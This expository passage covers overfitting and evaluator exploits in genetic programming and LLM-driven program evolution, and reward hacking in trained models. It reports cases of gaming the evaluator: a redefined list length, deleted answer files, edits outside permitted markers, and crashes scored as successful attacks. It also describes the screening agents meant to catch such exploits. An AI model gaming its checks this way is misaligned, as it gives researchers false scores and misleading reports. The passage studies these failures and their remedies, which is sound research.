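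In another experiment, the score measured how far a program's output was from the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. Many perfect scores suddenly appeared after one program deleted the files. The scoring code gave full marks if they were missing, so every other program then got full marks too.

The third exploit got around a limit on processor time. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

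### Plausible patches and correct ones

GenProg's creators reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches. They also examined patches from two related systems, RSRepair, which uses random search instead of GP, and AE, which searches in a fixed order. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect.

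| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible and equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

Most of the patches were not even plausible, because the evaluator often didn't check the output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which normally means it ran without error. For the programming language PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's evaluator ran it on the patched version. A patch could therefore break the script used to test it, and if the script crashed in a certain way, the evaluator recorded a pass.

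Often, only one test used the feature that contained the bug, so a plausible patch could pass every test by deleting the faulty code. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

(The table counts a patch as a deletion if it has the same effect as removing one statement or block, or as leaving a function or the program early. Many of the patches looked more complicated than that.)

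To see how much GenProg's search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which only removes functionality. It deletes code, returns early from a function, or forces a condition to be always true or always false. On the defects tested, GenProg's evolutionary search did no better than this systematic deletion. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2.

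The researchers then corrected the evaluator, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the same defects. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added a test for each of those two defects, GenProg produced no patches.

So better tests stopped GenProg from accepting bad patches but did not help it find good ones. One likely reason is that its search space rarely contained them. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's space. The score also gave the search little guidance. For most defects only one test failed at the start, so an unrepaired program scored one test below a complete repair. No intermediate score could show progress, which made the solutions isolated in the sense used earlier for fitness landscapes.

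A follow-up, *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), reports that plausible but incorrect patches are relatively abundant. A search that does no better than random sampling will therefore mostly find wrong patches when the test suite is weak, unless it has other information to guide it.

### Patches on tests the search never saw

Qi and colleagues judged patches by analysing them one at a time. Smith and colleagues instead gave each program two test suites, one to guide the repair and one to check the result. Their 998 faulty programs were student answers to six small exercises, with reference solutions of 13 to 24 lines. The course instructor wrote one suite from the exercise descriptions, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other from the reference solutions.

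GenProg found patches for about 60% of the programs it tried to repair. These patches passed all the instructor's tests GenProg was given, but the median patch passed 75% of the KLEE tests. More complete test suites led to better patches. If a program already passed most of its tests, GenProg and RSRepair were at least as likely to break held-out tests (those the search had not used) as to fix them.

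One exercise asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program handled five of the six possible orders of three different numbers, failing only when the second number was the smallest and the first was the largest. GenProg, guided by the KLEE tests, produced a patch that returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six KLEE tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the median, so the patch passed all six. But the patched program gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, and it handles only four of the six orders, one fewer than the original.

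That case also shows a general difference between the two suites. Patches evolved on the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches evolved on the instructor's tests did on the KLEE tests. Evidently, a test suite that covers every branch of a reference solution isn't necessarily a good guide for repair.

The students overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' patches and the tools'. This favours the tools, but the students were beginners, and the result may not hold for large programs.

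Some of GenProg's creators helped document these failures. Claire Le Goues co-wrote the study with two test suites, and Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer co-wrote the collection of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues still describe GenProg as often successful, and write that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all the cases they recount. The reruns with stronger tests are hard to reconcile with that as a general claim, though they involved different programs.

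Some repair systems don't use evolution or random search, but instead analyse a program's meaning and derive a patch from the tests by logical reasoning. Le, Thung and colleagues found in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair* that these systems also overfit. They search for patches differently, but still rely on tests that only partly specify the intended behaviour.

### Writing whole programs

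In program synthesis, GP has to produce a whole program from examples. PSB1, a standard benchmark, consists of the 29 beginners' exercises on which Helmuth and Spector compared selection methods. Helmuth (2015) counts a run as successful only if its program makes no errors on either the training set, which guides the search, or a separate test set.

PSB2, a harder set of 25 problems, appeared in 2021. It recommends 200 training cases and 2,000 test cases. In its first trials, PushGP, a GP system whose programs keep their data on stacks, had 100 runs on each problem and used lexicase selection. These are some of the results:

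| Problem | Runs that passed all training cases | Runs that also passed all test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a substitution cipher | 61 | 60 |
| Calculate fuel cost | 50 | 50 |
| Find the middle character | 66 | 57 |
| Check the length of a tweet | 42 | 31 |
| Find the greatest common divisor | 12 | 8 |
| Total distance of a bouncing ball | 2 | 0 |

Across all 25 PSB2 problems, about 90% of the programs that passed the training cases also passed the test cases. This is far better than the repair systems did, and the training cases probably account for much of the difference. There are 200 for each problem, they include hand-picked awkward inputs, and they check the program's actual answer. PushGP more often failed by finding no solution at all, and it solved only 13 of the problems.

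Problems with yes-or-no answers were more troublesome on PSB1. In one, the program must decide whether a word contains all the letters of another word. In the original runs with lexicase selection, 14 programs passed the training cases and none of them passed the test cases. A wrong program is much more likely to give the right answer when only two answers are possible, so PSB2 includes only one such problem.

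### Does bloat cause overfitting?

It is natural to suspect that long programs overfit more, because they have more room for special cases. A simple bound gives some support to this. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the search could produce H different programs, the probability that any such program passes is at most $H(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

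$$n \ge \frac{\ln H + \ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This holds however the search picks its program. Suppose the programs are sequences of instructions drawn from a set of 120, roughly the number that PushGP had on many PSB2 problems. For programs of ten instructions, 1,010 tests are enough to give 98% confidence that the error is at most 5%. For programs of twenty, 1,943 are enough, and each extra instruction adds about 93 tests.

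But the bound gives a sufficient number of tests, and fewer may be enough. It counts every program as a separate opportunity to be wrong, although many programs behave identically. PushGP's solutions mostly generalised well with only 200 tests.

Introns never affect the output, so they can't cause overfitting, but code that changes the output only on inputs outside the training cases can. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) tried removing such code from PushGP programs that had passed all their training cases. They deleted a few random pieces, kept the shorter program if its training errors were unchanged, and repeated this 10,000 times.

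Simplification cut most programs to half their size or less. On 23 of the 24 problems, it improved the share of programs that generalised or left it unchanged. The largest gain was about 25%, on the problem of finding the median of three numbers. Smaller programs also tended to generalise better, but the simplification result is stronger evidence because it compares each program with a shorter version of itself.

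Simplification can also do harm. Suppose every training case for a multiplexer has a1 = 1. The correct program (IF a1 (IF a0 d3 d2) (IF a0 d1 d0)) passes, but so does (IF a0 d3 d2), which ignores a1. Simplification would reduce the correct program to the shorter, wrong one. Whether removing code helps depends on whether the code was junk or handled a case that the training cases missed. In the 2017 experiments the removed code was mostly junk, though simplification made generalisation worse on one problem, Double Letters.

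Program repair provides contrary evidence. GenProg removes unnecessary changes from its patches, partly because a smaller patch should have less room for special cases. Smith and colleagues compared patches before and after this step and found no significant difference on held-out tests. RSRepair makes only one change per patch, and its median patch also passed 75% of those tests. Nearly all of the deletion patches are wrong, even though they are about as simple as a patch can be.

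These results show that small size does not prevent overfitting. They are weaker evidence on whether bloat makes it worse, because GP only patched programs that people wrote and could not bloat the rest of the code. The PushGP results don't settle that question for tree-based GP either, because, as Helmuth and colleagues point out, their representation and operators lack the tendency to bloat that program trees have. On this evidence, surplus code can contribute to overfitting, but weak tests are enough to cause it without bloat. The size controls described earlier therefore cannot replace better tests.

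### Remedies and their gaps

Held-out tests reveal overfitting but don't prevent it. If a user keeps restarting GP until a program passes the held-out tests too, those tests become part of the proxy. They can also miss the same inputs as the training cases. PSB2 puts all its hand-picked edge cases in the training set and samples the test set at random, so a rare kind of input that nobody thought to include in the training set will probably be absent from the test set too.

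Researchers can easily lose the separation between training and test cases when they reuse other benchmarks. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that writes programs with a language model, ranks them by their test results and repairs them. On PSB2, the system selects programs using the training cases, and the paper reports results on the test cases. The evaluation on HumanEval-X, another set of coding problems, has no comparable held-out set.

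Another remedy is to change the sample of training cases during the run. If each generation uses a different random subset, a special case for one test doesn't help a program when that test is absent. With this method, PushGP solved four PSB2 problems that it had failed before. On three of them, no earlier program had passed even the training cases, so the improvement isn't clear evidence of less overfitting. Smaller samples also need less computation per generation, which may explain part of the gain. Sampling also can't add a feature that is missing from the full pool of cases.

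Researchers can also calculate how many examples are needed, as *SynGuar* (2021) does for systems that write string-processing programs from examples. By default, it guarantees with a probability of at least 98% that the final program is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. That error rate is still too high for many purposes, and a guarantee of this kind applies only to inputs like those sampled.

Generated tests, which seem the most direct remedy, are not much use unless someone knows the right output for each new input. If the faulty program has no specification, software can't supply that output. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried two ways of using generated tests on 224 bugs in Java programs. The extra tests often changed which patch the repair system produced, but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

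Generated tests are more useful for rejecting patches. According to *Astor* (2018), the Opad method, which runs patched programs on large numbers of generated inputs, filtered out 321 of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg and similar systems. Another method, based on whether patches and tests behave alike, blocked 56.3% of incorrect patches without blocking any correct ones. Opad still missed about a quarter of the bad patches and the other method missed nearly half, and neither method produces correct patches to replace the ones it rejects.

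A counterexample is an input on which a candidate program gives the wrong answer. Adding it to the tests rules out that program and any others with the same fault. Qi and colleagues effectively did this by hand in their reruns, which produced 13 more wrong patches after the first round of new tests and none after the second. To find counterexamples automatically, a system needs a formal specification or a correct program to compare with, and anyone who already has a correct program has less need to evolve one.

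Other remedies add information that isn't in the tests. Prophet, a repair system, learns from successful human patches which kinds of change tend to be correct and ranks its candidate patches accordingly. Qi and colleagues report that it generated correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, compared with GenProg's 2.

### Judging patches from language models

Language models also draw on a great deal of information about how people write code, and they don't need a failing test to guide them. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) compared PushGP with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the PSB2 benchmark suite, using 200 or 50 training examples and 2,000 test cases. Its subtitle gives the result as "No Clear Winners".

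Repair researchers still distinguish between plausible and correct patches when a language model writes them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), the models first wrote 200 patches per bug. Most of the plausible ones appeared among the first 30, so later experiments generated only 30 per bug. Trying fewer patches reduces the chance that a wrong one passes by luck, but it doesn't help if the tests never check the feature that a patch breaks.

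The study therefore reports precision, the share of plausibly patched bugs that have a correct patch. On the 2015 figures, GenProg's precision was 2 out of 18, or 11%. Two researchers read every plausible patch and accepted it only if it was equivalent to the developer's fix. That check works on a benchmark of old bugs, but a new bug has no developer's fix to compare with.

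## When a language model writes the mutations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system for LLM-driven program evolution. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve can evolve files of up to hundreds of lines with only thousands of samples. OpenEvolve is an open-source system that works similarly.

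### How the loop works

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, divide this kind of search into five stages:

1. Select one or more parents from a database of earlier programs, based on their scores.
2. Build a prompt from the parents' code, a description of the problem and instructions for improving the code.
3. Send the prompt to a language model, which replies with an edit.
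4. Apply the edit and run the new program in the evaluator to get its score.
5. Store the program and its score in the database.

The prompt can also show the model other high-scoring programs as examples. To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with MAP-Elites.

The user writes the problem description, a simple starting program and the evaluator. In mathematics, the evolved program usually searches for a solution instead of outputting one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials.

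### What the new operator adds

Unlike subtree crossover, which cuts at random, a language model usually returns code that makes sense, and it can change several related lines at once. This is why thousands of candidates can be enough. However, the model may keep producing the same few structures, as Gurkan and colleagues found.

The prompt gives the designer a second way to steer the search. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane of $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew of sets with about $q^2 - q^{3/2}$ points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out on the order of $q \log q$ points, which is far fewer than $q^{3/2}$ when $q$ is large. When Georgiev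 and colleagues added to the prompt that the smaller size was possible, AlphaEvolve found sets of that size.

The model can also use a whole programming language and what it has learned about how people write code in it. A classical GP program contains only the primitives the designer chose, and no combination of AND, OR and NOT can change how the evaluator counts correct answers. A Python program can define new types of object, open files and call libraries, and a model trained on a lot of code can write programs that do so. This is a difference of degree, since GenProg's patches could already reach outside their task, as when one program deleted the files with the correct answers.

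### Exploits of the evaluator

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. One of them said the system had created a new type of list in which it "updated the meaning of length". When an evaluator checks an object's length in Python, it runs a method that belongs to the object, so a program that returns its own type of list can set the length to any number. If the score is the number of points in a valid arrangement, a list of three points can count as a million.

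The evaluator wrongly relied on an object supplied by the program it was testing. The study reports no specific fix. An evaluator could accept only Python's built-in list type, or it could have the program output plain numbers and then build the list from them itself.

Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their own experiments. One cause was that evaluators replaced a condition on infinitely many points, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a check at finitely many. Suppose the evaluator tests whether a function is positive at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

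$$f(x) = 0.01 - \sin^2(10\pi x)$$

equals 0.01 at all eleven points but falls to −0.99 halfway between them. A finer grid only moves the problem. A safe check also needs a limit L on how steep the function can be. If neighbouring test points are a distance h apart, the function can't fall more than Lh/2 below its lowest tested value. Here L is about 31 and h is 0.1, so the guaranteed minimum is only about −1.56, and the evaluator should reject the function.

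Some evaluators also produced false scores because they relied on unreliable judgements from cheap language models. Georgiev and colleagues propose careful evaluator design as the general remedy.

A missing result can also earn a high score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt for generating attacks on a language model and its misuse monitor. In early runs, the search sometimes produced attacks so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted the missing response as a successful attack. Counting it as a failure reduced the problem, and the search eventually raised the success rate of single attacks from 20% to 26%.

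### Two failures in one study

The most detailed account is *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenEvolve to find policies for discarding most of a language model's key-value cache. The cache stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, and for long prompts it can take up more memory than the model itself. A policy rates the tokens and returns the positions of the k tokens to keep. Its fitness is how well the model then does on RULER, a benchmark of long-prompt tasks.

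The last line of a correct policy was:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

The library function `argpartition` returns the positions of all tokens, rearranged so that the k best come last. The slice `[-k:]` then keeps only those k. In two of four runs, an edit removed the slice, so the policy returned every position and discarded nothing. The evaluator did not check how many positions came back. These are the scores when a policy is supposed to discard 88% of the cache:

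| Policy | RULER score |
|---|---|
| No compression | 95.7 |
| The two evolved policies, as first scored | 95.6 |
| FRC, the study's best policy | 84.6 |
| Best established policy | 70.6 |
| First evolved policy, with the slice restored | 68.2 |
| Second evolved policy, with the slice restored | 27.0 |

The first scores looked suspicious because they almost equalled the score without compression. Poudel and colleagues then required any such policy to return exactly k different, valid positions. If it doesn't, the evaluator rejects its output as invalid rather than giving it a low score.

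The other failure came in a run of 1,500 iterations. This time, the selection code lay outside two markers meant to show which part of the program the model could edit. At iteration 1264, a program scoring 95.61 took the lead after an edit had removed the same slice from the code outside the markers. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers when it applied edits, and its standard prompt did not mention them, although a comment in the program did.

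Poudel and colleagues propose rejecting all edits outside the markers, stating the rule in the prompt, and checking for outputs that keep everything.

Such exploits may come from the model's knowledge of how tests work or from simple mistakes. The new list type looks like the product of such knowledge, because making one takes several coordinated lines of code. Removing `[-k:]` deletes only five characters and could have been a slip. Selection would have favoured that edit either way, so its survival is weak evidence of why the model made it.

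### Why one exploit can ruin a run

If one in every thousand programs a model writes contains an exploit, someone who asks for a single program has a 0.1% chance of getting an exploit. A search that generates 1,500 programs has about a 78% chance of producing at least one, and selection will favour the exploit if it raises the program's score.

The inflated score then makes the program more likely to be selected as a parent. If later prompts show it as an example, the exploit can also spread to programs that don't descend from it. Islands delay the spread, but migration carries the highest-scoring programs from one island to another. When each new program starts from the best object found so far, one object with a false score can become the starting point for the rest of the search.

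An exploit can also hide real progress. At iteration 1073, the long cache run had found a genuine policy that scored 90.70 with 83% of the cache discarded, close to FRC's 91.2. A policy that really discards most of the cache is unlikely to outscore one that keeps it all, so a genuine improvement would probably not have overtaken the exploit. The search did not retain the earlier program, even though OpenEvolve uses both islands and MAP-Elites. Poudel and colleagues discarded the result from iteration 1264 and reported the one from iteration 1073.

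### Scores that are partly luck

A search can also appear to make more progress than it has, even without an exploit. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a known design and tried about 2,500 others.

The final design had a weighted error of 2.53% on the test data, compared with 3.53% for the starting design. It was statistically indistinguishable from the researchers' own best probes. The improvement on the test data was smaller than the scores during the search had suggested. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the early gain to luck. A probe's accuracy depends on the random values it starts from, so a search that keeps the best-scoring designs favours those that happened to start from good values.

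If 2,500 designs were equally good and their measured scores had independent, normally distributed noise, the top scorer would appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than it was. Averaging nine training runs per design would reduce this overestimate to about 1.2 of the original standard deviations. Kramár and colleagues used several training runs per design, and they recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimise.

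The test was not fully independent either, because the search score included some data with long prompts that the study otherwise used only for testing. According to the study, this probably didn't matter much, since the design also did well on a different model with different data.

### Successes with exact checks

The clearest successes come from problems where the evaluator can check a solution completely. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill a grid of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible. No three rows and three columns may have ones in all nine cells where they cross. An 11-by-21 grid has 165 × 1,330 = 219,450 such combinations of rows and columns, so a computer can test every one and give a score of −1 to any grid that breaks this rule.

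The search found a valid 11-by-21 grid with 116 ones. Mathematicians had already proved that more than 116 was impossible, so 116 is the exact maximum. Bhan and colleagues settled two other cases in the same way and gave lower bounds for 41 more, for less than $30 per case. The method doesn't always find the best grid, and it matched the known maximum in only four of seven cases that others had already solved. But any valid grid proves a lower bound, no matter how strange the program that produced it is.

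An all-or-nothing check is safe but can leave the search on a plateau. A mathematician who used AlphaEvolve wanted to give partial credit for cutting most of the edges of a shape with a few planes, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". To give partial credit without relaxing the main check, Bhan and colleagues had each program output a second grid, which could contain violations. The second grid earned up to half a point, with more credit for fewer violations relative to its number of ones.

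A second grid containing a single 1 has no violations, so it earns the full half point of this partial credit. This loophole does little harm, since adding a 1 to the valid grid earns at least a full point.

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Many of the problems involved finding a specific object that a computer could measure. When they wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes, the evaluator could test only a sample of them, so a high score no longer proved that the construction worked in general.

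One such problem concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof for a three-dimensional construction. A third system, AlphaProof, translated that proof into Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The proof for four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

FRC is a different kind of success, because its evaluator was a benchmark, RULER. It beat all the established policies in the comparison whenever at least 75% of the cache had to be discarded, on two models and two prompt lengths. Much of the credit belongs to the researchers, who changed the starting program and the available measurements when earlier searches stalled. The final starting program already scored about 91.2, and evolution added about 0.2. RULER does not cover everything a user might want. On a separate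 benchmark of long-document comprehension, Poudel and colleagues found that FRC scored 0.187, while an older policy scored 0.264.

Exact verification also has to cover the code around the mathematical test. A perfect test of whether points form a valid arrangement doesn't help if the evaluator then takes the number of points from a list whose reported length can be wrong.

### Critics and screening agents

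Checks on the output, such as counting the tokens a policy keeps, are reliable and take little compute, but each one catches only a failure that somebody foresaw. AlphaEvolve's interface therefore includes a critique agent, a language model that looks for known types of loophole before an experiment begins. Users can also test the evaluator on a few programs first, which takes much less compute than a search that may last days.

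Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critique agent was effective at finding common loopholes, but exploits still often appeared during the runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that there is limited evidence that these tools are effective. The mathematicians started with short runs, inspected the results and tightened the evaluator before committing to a long run. They had no strict limit on computing costs, so users with smaller budgets may not be able to repeat this cycle as often.

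Vesper, a system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, adds a check after each evaluation. A second agent reads the new program and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that the agent flags cannot become parents, so the check can catch an exploit that no one predicted before it passes to other programs.

The screening agent can reject an unusual but legitimate program, which loses a possibly useful idea, or miss an exploit, which then enters the population with its inflated score. With a miss rate of 10%, and assuming independent errors, the chance that at least one of seven exploits gets through is about 52%. The errors may not be independent, because a search that generates many variants of an exploit will keep whichever one passes the screen, much as Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his test.

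Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. More capable models produced exploits at higher rates. This result comes from a single task, but it suggests that a better model will not make up for a weak evaluator.

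## From fitness functions to rewards: the same proxy problem in trained models

Optimising a score can also produce unintended behaviour in reinforcement learning, which trains a single model rather than a population of programs. The model acts and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts its policy, the way it chooses actions, so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. A language model acts by writing text, and its reward may come from a set of tests or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Reward hacking, the counterpart of an evaluator exploit in genetic programming, occurs when the model earns a high reward without the intended behaviour.

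### How the evolved examples reached AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It illustrates the problem with an imaginary cleaning robot that might close its eyes if rewarded for seeing no mess. Its first real example is Bird and Layzell's evolved radio.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested that reward hacking is a deep and general problem, and predicted that it would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. The paper traced the problem to general causes rather than to individual designers. One cause was Goodhart's law. For example, a robot that cleans well may use a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain. Another was that something physical has to compute the reward, so an agent with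 enough freedom could alter the computation.

In 2018, Lehman and colleagues made the same connection from the evolutionary side. They offered the misspecified fitness functions they had collected as further examples for AI safety, and suggested digital evolution as a way to train intuitions about incentives. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published the same year, cited their collection when it defined reward gaming, in which a faulty reward function gives high reward to unwanted behaviour. It distinguished this from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward.

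Victoria Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples includes both evolved and trained systems. It began in 2018 with 30 examples and had about 60 when Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues discussed its lessons in *Specification gaming* (2020). They use the term for any behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome.

These citations show that AI safety researchers used evolved examples as evidence, but not that the idea of reward hacking came from GP. Amodei and colleagues also drew on theoretical work about agents that control their own reward, feedback loops in online advertising, and economics. The formal results below come from the mathematics of reinforcement learning and from statistics, not GP theory.

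Some cases are similar but have no known link. In 2017, researchers trained a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krčah had made almost the same mistake with his jumping creatures in 2008, when he measured the height of the block that started lowest. The two groups seem to have made the mistake independently, which is better evidence of a common cause than if one had cited the other.

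That cause also operates outside computing. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) describes reward hacking in evolution and machine learning as one form of a broader problem with incentives. For example, when the French colonial government in Hanoi paid people for rat tails, some started farming rats.

### When a proxy is hackable

The first formal definition of reward hacking came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average total reward that the proxy gives to policy π, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ the same for the reward the designer really cares about. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round:

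$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The reward is the sum over the rooms it cleans:

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: it prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
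| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: it prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

In the first row, the proxy can safely leave out one room but not two. The third and fourth rows differ only in the value of the kitchen, so it is hard to tell from looking at a proxy whether it is safe.

Even the safe proxies become hackable if the robot can choose at random. In the first row, for example, the proxy ignores the kitchen. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, earns an average of 0.5 a day in both proxy and true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns no proxy reward but a true reward of 1 a day.

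Skalse and colleagues proved that if all random policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. A policy's value under either reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. When those frequencies can vary continuously, some small change will raise one sum and lower the other unless the two sums always rise and fall together or one of them never changes. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

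For any finite set of policies, however, there is at least one useful unhackable pair of rewards. GP programs below a size limit form such a set. But an unhackable score can still mislead a search. In the four-bit trap, suppose the designer wants only 1111 and considers all other strings equally useless. The score never ranks a useless string above 1111, so it is unhackable, yet it leads most hill climbers to 0000.

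The definition is also very strict, because one wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the practical conclusion.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposed defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

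Suppose the three rooms are equally valuable and an ordinary robot cleans each of them on half of days, independently. A reward for the attic alone then has a correlation of about 0.58 with the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, earns a true reward of 1 per day, while the ordinary robot averages 1.5, so this is reward hacking. If the ordinary robot cleaned each room on only a fifth of days, it would average 0.6, and the attic robot would be an improvement.

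This looser definition is closer to what designers worry about, but what counts as hacking depends on the baseline, so an exploit that slightly beats a poor baseline doesn't count. The definition also makes positive results possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense.

### One round of selection

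Those definitions concern whether optimising a proxy could make things worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when it does, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the true quality of its answers.

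One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. This is a single tournament of size n, with no crossover, mutation or second generation, and the language model doesn't change. GP repeats its tournaments, and by the takeover formula, four generations of copying with tournaments of size seven select as strongly as one tournament of size $7^4 = 2{,}401$, provided the population is very large.

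Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, it depends only on n. Give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score. The best of n answers has rank u with density $n u^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

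With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the gain in true quality:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α describes the initial gain and β the loss that eventually outweighs it. Both depend on the proxy. To see the shape of the curve for best-of-n, take α = 1 and β = 0.3, which are invented values:

| Answers per question (n) | d | Gain in true quality |
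|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The true quality peaks at d = α/2β, or about 43 answers, while the proxy score of the chosen answer keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. Testing a prediction this way gives much stronger evidence than fitting a curve afterwards.

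### Why the true quality falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true quality of an answer with proxy score s is then

$$E[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, true quality rises only half as much as the proxy score. Kramár and colleagues had this problem of selecting lucky scores with their probes. Under these assumptions, the selected candidates are worse than their scores suggest, but selecting for higher scores still improves true quality.

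Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Strong optimisation leads to such answers, and the reward model scores them less reliably. Consistent with this, larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

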